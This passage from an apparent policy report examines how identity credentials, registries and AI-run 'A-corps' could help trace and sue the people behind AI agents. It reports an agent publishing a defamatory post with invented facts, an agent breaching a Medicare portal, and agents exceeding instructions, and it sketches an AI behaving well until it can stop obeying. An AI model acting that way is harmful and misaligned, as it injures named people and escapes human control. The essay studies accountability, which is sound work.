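| Identifier and delegation credential | Learn that a principal had authorised the agent, and complain to them through GitHub | Check what the agent may do, and act against the principal | Order the credential's issuer to name the principal |

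Even without a personhood credential or agent identification scheme, GitHub's *Terms of Service* require a human to create each account, provide a valid email address, and take sole responsibility for whatever happens under the account. These terms establish who is responsible in principle, but an email address is a poor way to find that person.

A court could probably have got further than Shambaugh in identifying the operator. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records that may reveal who it is, though judges often require some evidence that the claim is sound before they expose an anonymous writer. Any AI company the operator paid would have had billing details. "Impossible" therefore seems too strong, but the search could have been slow and expensive. Shambaugh might also have lost, because American law generally protects opinions. He would have had a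 better case over the invented facts than over being called insecure.

A personhood credential could have helped trace the operator by linking the agent's GitHub account to their own. The operator's phone would give GitHub the same pseudonym for every account they tried to open. If they already had a personal account, GitHub could have refused to open one for the agent, or allowed it and recorded that both belonged to the same person. A court could then have demanded the details of the personal account, which might have used the operator's real name. That would have undone much of their work to keep the agent's accounts separate. The operator could still have avoided this link by using a second issuer or borrowing somebody's credential. If the agent's account had been their only one, GitHub would have had just a pseudonym to ban.

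Shambaugh would have learned little from an agent identifier, since the account already presented itself as an OpenClaw agent. A signature would have been more useful to other projects, which could have blocked the same key before the agent reached them, but the operator could have made a new key in seconds. Shambaugh also asked who chose the words, and a signature couldn't have settled that, because a person who holds the agent's key can sign with it.

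A delegation credential would have helped a court most, if the issuer had verified the operator's identity using more than an email address. It probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, so its permissions would have included publishing posts, and a simple permission to publish doesn't distinguish a progress report from an attack on a named person. Requiring the operator to approve each post might have prevented it, but the operator had set up the agent to publish without review. The signed permission would have been more useful afterwards, as evidence that the operator had allowed this.

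An operator who took such care to stay hidden would probably not have volunteered for any of this. Shambaugh asks for agent identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. The requirement on platforms matters most in his case because the other measures depend on GitHub turning away agents that don't comply.

### The chance of reaching the right person

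Making someone answer for an agent's act takes four steps. An identity scheme has to cover the act, the records have to lead from the act to an agent and from the agent to a principal, and an authority has to be able to compel that principal. Let c be the chance that a scheme covers a harmful act, a the chance that the records then lead to the right agent, p the chance that they lead from the agent to its principal, and r the chance that an authority can reach the principal. Each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps worked. The chance that all four succeed is:

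c × a × p × r

With made-up values of 0.5 for coverage, 0.9 for each set of records and 0.5 for reach, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 20%. The next table shows how the result changes when one or more of these values improve.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Perfect records | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 | 25% |
| Coverage rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 36% |
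| Reach rises to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 36% |
| Coverage and reach both rise to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 66% |

Perfect cryptography and record-keeping would add only five percentage points, while better coverage or better reach would add sixteen. The weaker links have more room to improve, and each point gained there also adds more to the result. Ten extra points of coverage add about four points, compared with just over two for ten on either set of records.

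A registry can also cover a much smaller share of harmful acts than of agents. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are registered, and 10 registered agents and 30 unregistered ones each commit one harmful act. The registry covers 90% of agents but only 25% of harmful acts. With the other values unchanged, the chance of success falls to about 10%, so a government that reports only the number of registered agents could greatly overstate how well its scheme works.

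Tracing a harmful act is difficult partly because nobody governs the whole internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from agents that meet in open environments with no central authority. It finds that as agents move into open environments, the organisation that deployed them can use fewer of the available controls. For instance, GitHub can require an identifier for code submissions, but the same agent could publish its next attack through another host.

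Identifying the principal doesn't guarantee that a court can hold them accountable. *How to Count AIs* points out that a known principal may live outside the court's jurisdiction, be dead or hard to locate, or be unable to pay. Identity records can help locate the principal, but they don't help if the principal has no money.

The value of r also depends on the remedy. GitHub can ban somebody without knowing where they live, so for a ban r is close to one. If every user had to present a personhood credential, c would be close to one as well. Suppose a and p stay at 0.9, with p below one because some people use borrowed credentials. A ban would then reach the right person about 81% of the time. It would be a real penalty for someone who needs the site, but nobody would be compensated.

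### When the responsible company is known

In some of the most serious incidents, it is clear whose agent acted. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age (2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government didn't hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

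An agent identifier might have helped the portal's staff if they had noticed the requests and wanted to trace them, but it wouldn't have set a deadline for anyone at OpenAI to tell them. The delay in telling them lasted at least two months, and a duty to report such incidents quickly would address it much more directly than a registry would.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and made misleading statements about safety. The state knows whom to sue, but the court will have to decide what OpenAI should have done, and a perfect record of which agent acted would settle only part of that question.

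Companies may also accept that an AI system is theirs and still deny responsibility for it. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument. The customer knew which airline to pursue, so the dispute was over an ordinary question about a company's duties.

Operators of agents like MJ Rathbun might argue that they couldn't have predicted what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues think this defence is weak, because the legal test is usually whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm easier to foresee. By that reasoning, Shambaugh's posts may matter more in a later victim's case than they would have in his own, because anyone who set up a similar agent after reports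 like his were published had a public warning.

### Straw principals

A straw principal is a real person who appears in the records as an agent's principal but isn't the one responsible. Suppose a fraudster pays a student to pass the identity check and register a trading agent, which the fraudster then controls. After the agent cheats a supplier, a court follows the records to the student. Every signature is genuine, and the records identify a definite person, as He and colleagues require. They concede that the person identified may not be the one responsible.

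The Chinese system makes this somewhat easier because it checks a person's face once and then lets them link more agents without another check. The student could therefore lend their identity in one afternoon and never meet the fraudster again. He et al. accept that checking for each new agent would be a stronger defence. But it would burden every honest user, and a student who agreed to one face check might agree to five.

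A limit on agents per person reduces what one straw principal can do. Under Estonia's narrowed plan for one agent per individual, a fraudster who wanted fifty registered agents would have to recruit fifty people. That would cost more and create fifty possible witnesses, but the buyers of World accounts in Singapore and Berlin recruited people for modest payments.

Finding the student is still useful because they may know who paid them, and a bank may be able to follow the agent's profits to the fraudster. But the court may stop at the student because a case against them is easier to prove. If one named principal in five is a straw, the 20% chance in the earlier example falls to about 16%, and some of the remaining cases end with a penalty for somebody who barely understood what they had signed. An identity record should therefore start an investigation, and a court should want evidence of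 who controlled the agent and who profited before it treats the named principal as the culprit.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AIs, which victims could sue without first having to find a person. A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and the public keys its AIs use to sign.

The AI manager would hold a master key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as reading a network's settings without changing them or spending up to $100. Before accepting an order, a seller's computer would check the signature and the permission against the registry. *How to Count AIs* compares this to the certificate check that browsers already make whenever they connect securely to a website. An investigator could later follow the signatures from the order to the master key, then to the A-corp and its owners.

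An A-corp couldn't escape a claim by arguing that one of its AIs acted outside its role, as a human employer can sometimes argue about an employee. The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect some people to use A-corps voluntarily, partly because the structure limits how much money an AI can lose, but they think the law will eventually have to require them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no say in whether its AI is registered. Some AIs will lie about their registration, some customers will want anonymity for criminal reasons, and others will avoid asking questions. In an attempt to raise coverage in the earlier calculation, the law would require agents that take significant actions to register, and businesses to check that those agents have done so.

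The proposal leaves some doubt about privacy. It describes public ownership records, but also says that a seller ordinarily needn't learn the owner's identity, much as a shop needn't know who is behind a card number. If anybody can search the registry, though, a seller can look the owner up. Owners would have that privacy only if the registry restricted access to their names.

A more serious problem for victims is that A-corps would normally have limited liability, like the companies in the Delaware proposal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib are open to stricter liability if experience shows it is needed, but they argue that making owners pay more wouldn't deter harm the owners had no practical way to prevent. They may be right about deterrence, but the victim would still bear the loss. Compulsory insurance would help more than asking a court to hold the owners personally liable, because the victim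 wouldn't have to win a second argument about the owners' conduct.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on AI-run companies because they would mostly be useful for crime, and has raised the possibility that they would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments could refuse unregistered AIs access to American markets and computing power. That threat should work on companies that want American customers, but much less well on an agent running on a home computer.

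Penalties can in principle influence software that has no feelings, though some doubt this. An AI doesn't need to fear losing money, as long as it acts to achieve goals and can recognise that it needs money to achieve them. Experiments would have to show whether real agents become more careful when their company's funds are at stake, and nobody has yet run an A-corp.

An AI might also behave well until it has gathered enough resources to stop obeying. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that A-corps would keep those resources where the state could see and confiscate them, and that other A-corps would help resist a rogue one because they benefit from a stable legal order. But confiscation works only while the state is stronger than the company, and A-corps might find it more profitable to cooperate with a rogue than to fight it.

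A related worry is that successful A-corps would gradually take over much of the economy. The reply is that somebody will collect the profits from automation anyway, and that voters could tax A-corps, share out the money, or keep AIs out of critical industries. This assumes voters would still have that power after A-corps had become very rich.

If the law had required A-corps in February 2026, the operator would have had to register one for MJ Rathbun, and GitHub would have had to check its credentials before accepting code or publishing the blog. Shambaugh could then have sued the A-corp without first finding the operator. But if the A-corp had held only $200, he could have collected at most $200 unless he persuaded a court to make the owner pay the rest.
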